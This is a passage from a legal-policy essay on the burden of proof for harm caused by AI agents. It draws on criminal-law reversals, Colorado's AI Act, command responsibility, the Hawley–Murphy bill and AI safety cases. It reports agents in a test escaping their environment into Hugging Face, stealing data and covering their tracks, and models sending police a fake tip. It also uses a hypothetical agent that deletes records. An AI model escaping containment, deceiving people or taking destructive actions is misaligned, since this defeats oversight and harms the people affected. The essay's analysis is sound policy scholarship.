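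Juries do not give reasons, so nobody knows which gap mattered most. Ashurst's *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence* concludes that companies face a "high bar" in showing that their procedures were adequate despite the bribery. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that the case sets any precedent. Prosecuting a dormant company that had reported itself was certainly odd. The managing director was also involved in the bribery, which would make almost any procedures look poor. The prosecution's complaints are still a useful guide to what a deployer should expect, and a general policy of "using AI responsibly" would be about as unpersuasive as the laminated card.

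Canadian courts have more experience with the due diligence defence. Ronda Vanderhoek surveys prosecutions for pollution and illegal fishing in Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom*. The defendant must prove that it had a proper system to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work. Perfection is not required. Courts consider factors such as the gravity and foreseeability of the harm, the available alternatives, industry standards, cost, and how promptly the defendant responded to the problem.

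Most of the defendants whose cases she describes lost:

- Gould, an experienced lobster fisher, measured his catch with a gauge that he had not compared with the fisheries department's own gauges.
- Boyd set crab traps so close to a closed area that they drifted into it. He contacted the authorities the next day, but care after an offence does not prove care before it.
- Gemtec, an engineering firm, planned the closure of a landfill whose toxic liquid ran into a river. It had received a warning that the plan might be illegal, and produced no evidence that it had asked the federal regulators.
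- The defendants in *Arbuckle*, caught with undersized herring, offered no evidence of diligence at all and simply attacked the inspectors' sampling.

The exception was a captain named Harris. His crew broke the rules by ignoring his instructions, but they had followed those instructions for well over a year, and the judge accepted that he could reasonably expect them to continue. A deployer might similarly argue that its agent had spent a year obeying an instruction not to delete records. This argument would be less convincing if the developer had replaced the underlying model the week before the agent disobeyed.

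None of this gives a reliable success rate. Vanderhoek writes partly to advise prosecutors and picks cases that teach a lesson. Prosecutors presumably also drop many cases when a company shows them good records, so the defences that reach a judge are likely to be the weaker ones. For a deployer relying on a diligence defence, the overall odds matter less than whether it can prove what it did before the accident.

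### The presumption of innocence

A reversed burden in criminal law is open to challenge under the presumption of innocence, which both the European Convention on Human Rights and Canada's Charter of Rights protect, because a court may convict a defendant who is quite possibly innocent. Courts have still accepted some reversals.

The leading European case, *Salabiaku v France* (1988), concerned a man who collected a trunk containing 10 kilograms of cannabis from a Paris airport. He said he had been expecting a parcel of food. French customs law presumed that whoever possessed smuggled goods was responsible for them. The European Court of Human Rights held that countries may use such presumptions within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake for the defendant and whether they can still mount a real defence. It found no violation because the French judges had weighed the evidence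 for themselves.

British judges then had to decide the limits of reverse burdens. In *R v Lambert* (2001), police caught a man with a bag containing two kilograms of cocaine. The statute appeared to make him prove that he did not know what was in the bag, and the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. Most of the House of Lords judges thought that human-rights law would allow only an evidential burden. A defendant would have to produce some evidence of ignorance, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

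The House of Lords considered two more reverse burdens in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004). A driver who is drunk in charge of a parked car can avoid conviction by proving that there was no likelihood of his driving it. The judges left the full legal burden on him because the maximum sentence was short and he knew his own plans better than anyone. They reduced the burden for people accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation, who faced up to ten years in prison. The statute required them to prove that they had taken no part in the organisation's activities while it was banned, and a majority thought an innocent person might find that practically impossible.

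Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act had already survived the same challenge. In *Davies v HSE* (2002), a reversing vehicle killed a contractor at a plant-hire business, and the owner argued that he should not have to prove he had done everything reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal disagreed because he had chosen to run a business that exposed people to risk, the prosecution still had to prove that he had failed to keep them safe, and he knew better than anyone which precautions he had considered. It also noted that the offence did not carry a prison sentence. That last reason no longer holds, because a 2008 Act, in force since January 2009, allows sentences of up to two years.

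Canada's Supreme Court was more divided, upholding the reversed burden by five votes to four in *R v Wholesale Travel* (1991). The case concerned a travel company charged with misleading advertising, an offence for which an individual could go to prison for five years. The majority thought that regulators could rarely prove a lack of care inside a business, and Justice Cory stressed that companies enter regulated markets by choice. The minority would have required the company only to produce some evidence of care, leaving the prosecution to prove a lack of it.

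### When a criminal reversal is acceptable

In an English civil case, moving the legal burden to the defendant changes the result only when the probability of carelessness, *p*, is exactly 0.5. In a criminal case, it also lowers the standard of proof. A prosecutor who has to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt might need *p* to be at least 0.95. If the defendant has to prove that it was more likely than not careful, the court convicts whenever *p* is 0.5 or more. Defendants with *p* from 0.5 up to 0.95 are then convicted instead of acquitted, including one that the court thinks has a 45% chance of being innocent of carelessness.

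Whether this is tolerable depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *W* be the harm done by convicting a careful defendant and *G* the harm done by acquitting a careless one. Convicting does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pG*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *G*).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *W* is ten times *G*, the court should convict only when *p* exceeds about 0.91. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if convicting an innocent defendant is exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one. That is plausible when the penalty is a modest fine on a company, but hardly plausible when it is a prison sentence.

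A reversed burden also gives careful defendants a reason to produce their records, which changes the evidence before the court. Suppose prosecutors charge 100 companies, of which 50 were careful. If 45 of those 50 can prove it, the court wrongly convicts five, but if only 20 can, it wrongly convicts 30. The rule's fairness can therefore vary by industry, depending on whether companies can keep good records and routinely do so.

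Putting this together with the rulings, a criminal reversal seems acceptable under these conditions:

- The prosecution still proves the dangerous event and the defendant's connection with it.
- The penalty is a fine, or at least nowhere near a long prison sentence.
- A careful defendant can normally prove its care from records it controls.
- An evidential burden would be too weak, because the defendant could produce one favourable document and leave the prosecution to guess at the rest.

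The third condition explains the House of Lords' decisions better than the length of the prison sentence alone does. *Wholesale Travel* fits the second condition badly, and the Canadian minority had the better argument where individuals might go to prison.

A law that fined the logistics firm unless it proved its diligence could meet all four conditions. A law that imprisoned the employee who typed the instruction could not, because the employee would have no control over the company's records and might have left by the time of the trial. The proposal for AI agents concerns compensation, so the presumption of innocence does not prevent it. A legislature that also wanted criminal penalties for deployers would have to justify those separately.

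### Care by checklist

Under some statutes, courts must presume that a deployer took reasonable care if it completed certain steps. The best-known example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for instance in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. A deployer earned the presumption by following the Act's rules, which included running a risk-management programme, assessing each system's impact at least once a year and telling people when the system helped decide something important about them. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, and he would have had to rebut the presumption to prove that such a deployer had breached its duty.

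The Act never took effect. Colorado had postponed it to 30 June 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court that spring. LawFuel reports that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April, the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law, and that a judge suspended enforcement three days later. The legislature voted to replace the Act, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May.

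The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says that it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Without a general duty of care, the presumption of care no longer serves a purpose. The attorney general remains the only enforcer and can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

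The attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement does not bind future decisions and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. He asks for a written rule that would let companies correct mistakes after a warning. The complaint is reasonable, because a small deployer can follow a list of requirements much more easily than it can predict what a judge will find adequate.

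But a firm can complete the list without being careful. Suppose a law modelled on Colorado's original Act covered the deleted records. The logistics firm has a risk-management programme and an up-to-date impact assessment, but has left the agent with permission to delete everything. The court would have to presume that the firm took care unless the customer proved otherwise. To prove carelessness, the customer would need the permission settings, which the firm holds. The presumption would therefore recreate the problem that a reversed burden is supposed to remedy.

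The GDPR is more cautious. A controller that follows an approved code of conduct or holds an approved certificate may use this as part of its proof, but the judge still examines its actual security. A law on AI agents could go a little further by presuming care, but only for the particular precaution a firm has documented. A certificate for the agent would then support the firm's choice of product, but the firm would still have to prove that it had set the agent's permissions carefully.

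## Command responsibility as a model

International criminal law already requires superiors to take "all feasible measures" against crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Under this doctrine, called command responsibility, a superior who fails to prevent or punish such crimes is criminally liable. People who write about autonomous systems often borrow from the doctrine because a commander, like a deployer, may have to answer for acts they neither carried out nor ordered.

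Command responsibility is a poor precedent for reversing the burden of proof, however. The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including the commander's failure to take the required measures. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the accused a right not to face "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The doctrine can help a legislature decide what duties deployers should have, but it does not support making them prove that they met those duties.

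### From Manila to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before American troops landed. Over the following months, Japanese forces murdered and raped civilians on an enormous scale, above all in Manila. After the surrender, an American military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control his troops. The charge did not accuse him of ordering the crimes or knowing about them. He replied that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had not known about the crimes. The prosecution argued that the crimes were so widespread that he must have permitted or secretly ordered them. This inference resembles the one drawn from the falling flour barrel. The commission sentenced him to death.

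In *In re Yamashita*, decided in February 1946, the US Supreme Court refused by six votes to two to intervene in the case against General Tomoyuki Yamashita, and the army hanged him later that month. The majority held that a commander must take the measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances" to protect prisoners and civilians, but it did not review the evidence against Yamashita. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and had then charged him with failing to control it.

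The ruling left it unclear whether a commander had to know anything about the crimes to be held responsible. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, settled the question. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure that their troops know the rules, to step in when they learn of a likely breach, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

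The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia turned these duties into a test with separate elements. Its Čelebići case concerned a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb prisoners in 1992. In 1998 the judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, although he argued that nobody had formally put him in charge for much of the time. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated the local war effort and later led a group of army units, because he did not command the camp. The appeal judges confirmed in 2001 that even substantial influence over the guards was not enough for command responsibility.

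Article 28 of the Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, kept most of this test but split it into a stricter version for military commanders and a more lenient one for civilian superiors.

### What the prosecution has to prove

The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish those crimes. Rank is good evidence of control but not proof, since a colonel's men may have stopped obeying him. A militia leader with no formal rank may also have effective control.

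Command responsibility also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If soldiers shell a house because they reasonably believe enemy troops are inside, and a family dies, there may be no crime for their commander to be responsible for.

Courts have disagreed most about what the superior must have known. Suppose guards kill a prisoner, and the officer in charge did not know they were dangerous. In one version, the officer had received but not read a report that the same guards had killed a prisoner the week before. In the other, no report existed because the officer had never asked for one.

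| Test | Unread report | No reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal: "had reason to know" | Enough | Not enough |
| Rome Statute, military commander: "should have known" | Enough | Probably enough |
| Rome Statute, civilian superior: "consciously disregarded" clear information | Not enough, unless the superior knew roughly what the report said | Not enough |

In the Čelebići appeal, the judges held that the information only had to be available to the superior, who did not need to have read it. It could be general, such as a warning that some soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. But the judges refused to convict a superior merely for neglecting to find out. ICC judges took a stricter view of "should have known" in 2009, when they sent the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial. They said Article 28 requires military commanders to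 seek out information about what their troops are doing.

Finally, the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution. Punishing the guards afterwards does not excuse an officer who could have stopped them. Article 28 also requires the crimes to have happened "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. This is hard to apply when the superior failed only to punish the crimes, since a later failure cannot cause an earlier crime. The Čelebići trial judges rejected a separate causation requirement for that reason.

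For civilian superiors, the prosecution must also prove that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. A factory director might be responsible for crimes workers commit against forced labourers on the production line, but not for crimes they commit with a militia outside work.

A company director is a civilian superior. Applying Article 28 directly to the logistics firm would therefore mean using the more lenient civilian test, and the customer would have to show that the firm's managers ignored clear information that the agent was about to delete the records. The usual reason for treating civilians more leniently is that they lack a general's power over subordinates. That reason does not fit deployers of AI agents, who can cut off an agent's access and so have more direct control over it than a general has over a soldier. If a legislature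 does use Article 28 as a model, the military test makes more sense.

### The acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba

Bemba led a rebel movement in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops, eventually about 1,500 of them, into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. Over the next few months the troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians, while Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. In March 2016 ICC trial judges found that he had known about the crimes and convicted him as a military commander. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

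Bemba had set up an inquiry, which led to the trial of several soldiers for minor looting. He had also warned the troops in a speech, sent a mission to a town with reported abuses, and exchanged letters about the allegations. The trial judges found these efforts half-hearted and thought he had mainly wanted to protect his movement's reputation. They listed what he could have done instead, such as training the troops properly, dismissing officers, keeping soldiers away from civilians and withdrawing from the country.

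On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. They found that many of the crimes fell outside the charges. On the rest, they held that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that his measures were inadequate.

The majority said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure and may weigh costs and benefits when choosing among them. They warned trial judges against hindsight. Listing the crimes alongside measures the commander might have taken does not prove that he acted unreasonably at the time. Judges must specify what he should have done, because abstract possibilities are "very difficult to disprove". They must also consider the number of crimes, since a response that is adequate for five thefts may be inadequate for five hundred.

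The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a remote commander. Bemba's troops were in a foreign country, and he depended on its authorities to investigate there. The majority found that the trial judges had not dealt properly with his argument that he had written to that country's prime minister about the allegations. It also found that they were wrong to count his concern for his movement's reputation against him, because a measure can be adequate whatever its motive.

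Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had abandoned the deference that appeal judges normally show to findings of fact, and had faulted individual findings instead of asking whether a reasonable court could have convicted on all the evidence. They believed it could have, because Bemba was in touch with his officers, had the power to discipline them, and could, from where he was, order an inquiry or withdraw the troops.

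The dissenters have the better argument on distance. Being far away makes it harder to interview witnesses but not much harder to order troops home, and Bemba did order them home in March 2003. But the majority was right to insist that judges name the measure a commander failed to take, and this requirement matters a good deal for the proposal on AI agents.

If deployers had to prove that they took every feasible step, they would have to disprove the kind of abstract possibility that worried the ICC majority. The logistics firm might prove that it narrowed the agent's permissions, required human approval and kept a separate copy of the records. The customer's lawyer could then suggest further precautions, and the firm would lose if it failed to answer even one.

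A legislature could address this by requiring the customer to name the precautions it says the firm failed to take. The firm would then have to prove that it took each one, or that the precaution was not feasible or would not have helped. The customer could do its part fairly easily, because an outsider can think of the obvious precautions without seeing the firm's files. But an outsider could not know, for example, that one of the firm's engineers had recommended an unusual precaution a month earlier, so the firm would also have to disclose its internal warnings and risk assessments.

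### From soldiers to software

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) makes one of the fullest arguments for extending the doctrine. It proposes that courts treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates", and it adapts a commander's traditional duties to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders afterwards. Training becomes designing, testing and correcting the system. Intervention becomes monitoring it in real time, with a way to override or halt it. Because software cannot be disciplined, discipline applies to the people responsible for the system.

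Each element of the doctrine fits an ordinary business agent differently.

**Effective control.** The logistics firm has plenty of control before the agent starts work, because it chooses the task and the permissions and can decide not to use the agent at all. It has much less once the agent is running, if the deletion takes only nine seconds. A general has less control beforehand, because soldiers make their own decisions, but usually has more time to stop them from committing a crime. A court should therefore look mainly at how the firm set up the agent, and should give little weight to an off switch that nobody could have reached in time.

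Scharf and Bazzy would extend the idea of a commander to developers, procurement officers and operators, because all of them shape what a military AI system does. This goes well beyond existing law. The Čelebići judges acquitted Delalić because his influence did not amount to control. A developer that can still update or suspend a model may have effective control over it, but a procurement officer who signed a contract two years ago almost certainly does not.

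**A subordinate's crime.** This element is the hardest to apply to AI. War crimes normally require intent or knowledge, and software has neither in the legal sense. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks the capacity for intent and conclude that prosecutors should look for the people at fault. But if the system cannot commit a crime, and the soldier who relied on it made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy also discuss the soldier's liability. An operator who strikes civilians because an AI system labelled them as fighters did intend to strike that target, so the case may depend on whether relying on the label was a reasonable mistake.

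A compensation rule can avoid the difficulty by dropping the requirement of a crime. Under the four-part proposal, the claimant proves only the harm and the agent's part in it. However, requiring a crime by the subordinate ensures that a commander answers only for something clearly wrong. An agent can cause a loss without anything having gone wrong, for example by outbidding a competitor at an auction. A statute would therefore have to limit the proposal to losses that the law already protects people against.

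**Knowledge.** Commanders rarely know in advance which soldier will commit a crime. Deployers are in a similar position, but they may have much better statistics. Suppose each storage agent has a 2% chance per year of wrongly deleting records, and the failures are independent. A firm with one agent can honestly say that it does not expect a deletion. A firm with 100 agents has a

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

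chance of at least one deletion during the year. It knows that a deletion is likely, though not which agent will cause it or when. A test based on knowledge would treat the second firm as more blameworthy, although its agents are exactly as safe as the first firm's.

The same difficulty arises in war. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Israel's army used an AI system called Lavender to score people in Gaza by their similarity to Hamas operatives. It initially flagged as many as 37,000 men as potential militants, with an error rate of up to 10%. An officer relying on it would have had reason to expect that up to 3,700 of these men were wrongly flagged, without knowing which ones. The Čelebići judges might have found that a known error rate, like a warning about drunken soldiers, was enough to require further inquiry. It is less clear that an officer with only that figure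 "should have known" of a particular crime.

For agents, it makes more sense to ask whether the deployer had reduced the remaining risk as far as it reasonably could. The proposal uses this test, and the deployer's knowledge matters in deciding which steps were feasible. Scharf and Bazzy point out that a commander must look for information that is reasonably available and cannot simply trust a subordinate's assurances. Britain's nuclear regulator expects much the same of operators, and deployers should have this duty too.

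**Prevention and punishment.** A deployer can prevent harm much as a commander can, by restricting an agent, supervising it or no longer using it. It cannot usefully punish an agent, but it can investigate what happened and change the settings. This may work better than punishing a soldier, because the same correction can apply to every copy of the agent at once. If the fault lies in the model, though, the deployer needs the developer to investigate and repair it, much as Bemba needed a foreign government's help. The dissenters' answer applies here too, since a firm that cannot find out why its agent deletes records can still take the agent out of service.

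Commanders must also report crimes to the authorities, a duty that few deployers have. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that American law does not require AI companies to report when somebody hacks their most advanced models or uses them for hostile purposes. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, as Stanciuc reports. It did so after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during a test. Prompt reporting could protect other customers, even though it would not help the one whose records were already gone.

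### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the wider problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control and predict it, and that nobody fully can once the machine learns from experience. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon chose to commit an atrocity, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not have predicted it, or the officer, who could not have controlled it, and meaningless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

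The argument does not adequately distinguish an unpredictable act from an unforeseeable risk. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open cannot predict which visitor it will attack, but we readily blame him for leaving it open. An officer who sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded city can be blamed for the same reason. The argument is stronger where a weapon kills civilians even though people tested it thoroughly and had good reason to trust it. There may then be nobody to blame, as with many accidents that involve no machine.

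Human Rights Watch raised a narrower objection in *Mind the Gap* (2015), arguing that command responsibility would rarely apply to users of fully autonomous weapons, because a robot cannot commit a crime in the legal sense and its commander may not learn of an attack in time to stop it. Guido Acquaviva, whose 2023 article Scharf and Bazzy cite as skeptical, noted that Article 28 assumes human subordinates and so could leave a gap when weapons act by themselves.

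Scharf and Bazzy reply that judges can adapt the existing rules, and that a negligence standard would make commanders deploy AI more responsibly. They have a good case for systems like Lavender, which recommend targets for people to approve, because a commander who demands more targets and leaves officers no time to check them is a familiar kind of wrongdoer. But their argument relies partly on the claim that decision-support systems do not make decisions autonomously, so it is weaker for weapons that do. Judges would also find it difficult to adapt the rules, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would certainly argue that treating software as a subordinate does that.

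Scharf and Bazzy also note that opaque AI systems make "should have known" hard to apply, since a commander may be unable to foresee a violation. They propose more explainable systems and better monitoring. Until those exist, prosecutors would often fail to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt, so the gap would persist even if courts accepted the theory.

A court can order a firm to compensate a customer for a deletion by the firm's AI agent without finding that anyone at the firm deserves punishment. The responsibility gap is therefore a serious objection to prosecuting commanders over autonomous weapons, but a weak argument for the reverse burden, which is only one of several ways to compensate the customer.

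### The Hawley–Murphy bill

In the United States, the nearest thing to command responsibility for AI agents is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. It was partly prompted by an incident in July, when OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models and agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

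Ohm told senators that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee did these things. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA in its present form for such cases.

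Others think existing law goes further. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it had not known they might, but that after several incidents no other company can. This is close to the Čelebići judges' view that a general warning is enough, but it reads "knowing" very broadly, since a company can know that agents sometimes hack other people's computers without knowing that a particular agent is about to do so.

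The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a company could be liable under the CFAA's reckless damage provision if it disables safeguards on a capable model while leaving it connected to outside networks. But the provision also requires the defendant to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. A prosecutor would have to explain how a company intended an intrusion it had neither ordered nor expected.

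The bill would amend the CFAA to cover both operators, who correspond roughly to deployers, and developers. As 葉 summarises it, an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

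These standards resemble the two halves of Article 28. The developer's standard is like the military commander's test, under which "should have known" is enough, while the operator's is closer to the civilian superior's test, which requires awareness. Applying the commander's test to the developer is odd if the deployer is seen as the commander, since the operator gives the agent its task and access. It makes more sense if developers understand a model's hacking abilities better than their customers do.

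The operator's standard could be less lenient than it seems. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would have to decide whose recklessness the bill covers. Before the announcement, Hawley said that he wanted to make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under that test, an operator would be liable for consciously taking an unjustified risk, even if it did not know that its agent would hack anyone. A firm that gave an agent stolen-password tools and hoped it would do no harm would therefore be liable, but might escape liability under a strict reading of the knowledge test.

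The term "reasonable safeguards" would leave judges to decide which precautions count. OpenAI's test shows why a fixed list would be hard to write. Researchers measuring what a model can do may have a good reason to switch off its refusals, but then they need to isolate the test more strictly. The reasonable safeguard might be to disconnect the test from the internet, even if the model had no built-in restrictions.

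Nothing in 葉's account of the bill suggests a reversed burden. Prosecutors would presumably have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and civil claimants theirs on the balance of probabilities. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025 with Hawley as co-sponsor, states the usual civil rule explicitly. According to its text on congress.wiki, the claimant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Roll Call reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, a tougher standard for developers.

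Leaving the burden on prosecutors is right for the criminal part of the bill, because Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Leaving it on plaintiffs in the civil part is less obviously right. Deleting the records would probably not count as hacking, since the logistics firm had given the agent access to its own storage. But suppose the agent had guessed the password to the customer's server and deleted the files there. To win under the bill, the customer would have to prove what the firm knew about its agent beforehand, and most of that evidence would be in the firm's own test results and emails.

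## Proof of safety before deployment

A compensation rule requires proof only after the records are gone. A legislature could instead prohibit the logistics firm from running its agent until the firm has shown that the agent is acceptably safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the firm may not run the agent.

Requiring proof of safety before deployment protects people whom a right to compensation would not help, such as the customers of a firm with no assets. But it burdens every deployer, including the many whose agents would never have caused harm, and someone has to review every application. Chemicals law and drug law handle this review very differently.

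### Chemicals and medicines

REACH, the EU's chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), generally requires companies to register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency before they make or import a tonne or more of it a year. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". The required data increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. From 10 tonnes, a company must also write a safety report on the substance's hazards and, if it is dangerous, on how people and the environment will be exposed to it.

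The agency then has three weeks to check that the file is complete, and the company may start if it hears no objection. The REACH regulation expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance describes REACH as placing the burden of proof on companies, but in court this would be closer to an evidential burden than a legal one.

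Closer scrutiny comes later, if at all. EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports* summarises a recent five-year review, which found that the files had improved but many substances still awaited full evaluation. In 2020 the European Commission announced a revision of REACH, partly to make companies' files comply with the rules. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission has postponed its proposal several times.

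American drug law also once let a company sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress changed the law in 1962, and a company must now wait for the FDA's approval, show that its drug is safe, and provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that it works.

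After several years of trials on people, the FDA's doctors and statisticians examine the data themselves and aim to decide on most new drugs within eight to twelve months. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients, though critics thought some of the fall had other causes.

A drug-style review of the storage agent would cost more than it was worth. Suppose again that the agent saves €30,000 a year. With narrower permissions and human approval, it is worth €15,000 a year after subtracting the cost of these precautions and the remaining expected loss. If the firm was going to take both precautions anyway, a ten-month review would waste €12,500, and a three-week wait about €870.

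If a firm would otherwise have taken neither precaution, its agent is worth €10,000 a year, and a review that forced it to take both would raise this to €15,000. Even so, the added value would not make up for the delay until two and a half years after the application, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

A legislature could borrow the idea of tonnage thresholds and require more proof as the possible harm grows. For agents, the obvious measure is which irreversible actions they can take. An agent that only reads files might be exempt, one that can delete them might need a registration, and one that controls valves at a water company might justify months of review.

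### A safety case for the storage agent

Reviewers need test results and an argument for why those results show that the system is safe enough. In several dangerous industries, operators set out this argument and its evidence in a safety case. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective (such as keeping a risk below a stated level), the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

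The logistics firm's top claim might be that the agent has less than a 0.5% chance per year of destroying a customer's records beyond recovery. The claim would cover one run a week on the firm's storage account, with the current model and permissions. Three sub-claims would support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom tries to delete records it should keep | 1,000 trial runs on a copy of the storage account, with no wrong attempt | The agent may behave differently in real work |
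| A wrong deletion needs an employee's approval, and the employee refuses | The permission settings, and a trial in which employees refused 18 of 20 planted requests | Employees may check harder during a trial |
| The firm can restore anything the agent deletes | Nine successful restorations in ten drills, using a separate copy | Ten drills are very few |

A thousand clean runs don't prove that the agent never goes wrong. An agent that made a wrong attempt in 0.3% of runs would still have a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of completing all of them without one. The firm can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. Over 52 weekly runs, a rate of 0.3% gives a

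1 − 0.997⁵² ≈ 14.5%

chance of at least one wrong attempt during the year. Employees miss about one wrong request in ten and restoration fails about one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the risk of a permanent loss is 14.5% × 10% × 10%, or about 0.15%, which is well below the limit.

The weakest claim is the one about the agent's own behaviour. If the agent behaves worse in real work than in the trial, and one wrong attempt a year is practically certain, the risk rises to 1%, twice the limit. It is also doubtful that the approval step and the separate copy are independent safeguards, because a single flaw in the storage software could let the agent bypass the approval step and reach the copy.

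A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the design faults behind the fire. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

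### Affirmative safety for AI

Proposals to require such proof for AI have mostly concerned developers. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) extends the duty to anyone "developing or deploying" high-risk AI, who would have to show that risks stay below limits set by a regulator. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons.

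No test could establish a figure that small for an event that has never happened. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require the technical teams on a single, centralised AI project to present a safety case to the project's board before passing each of several thresholds. It says that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

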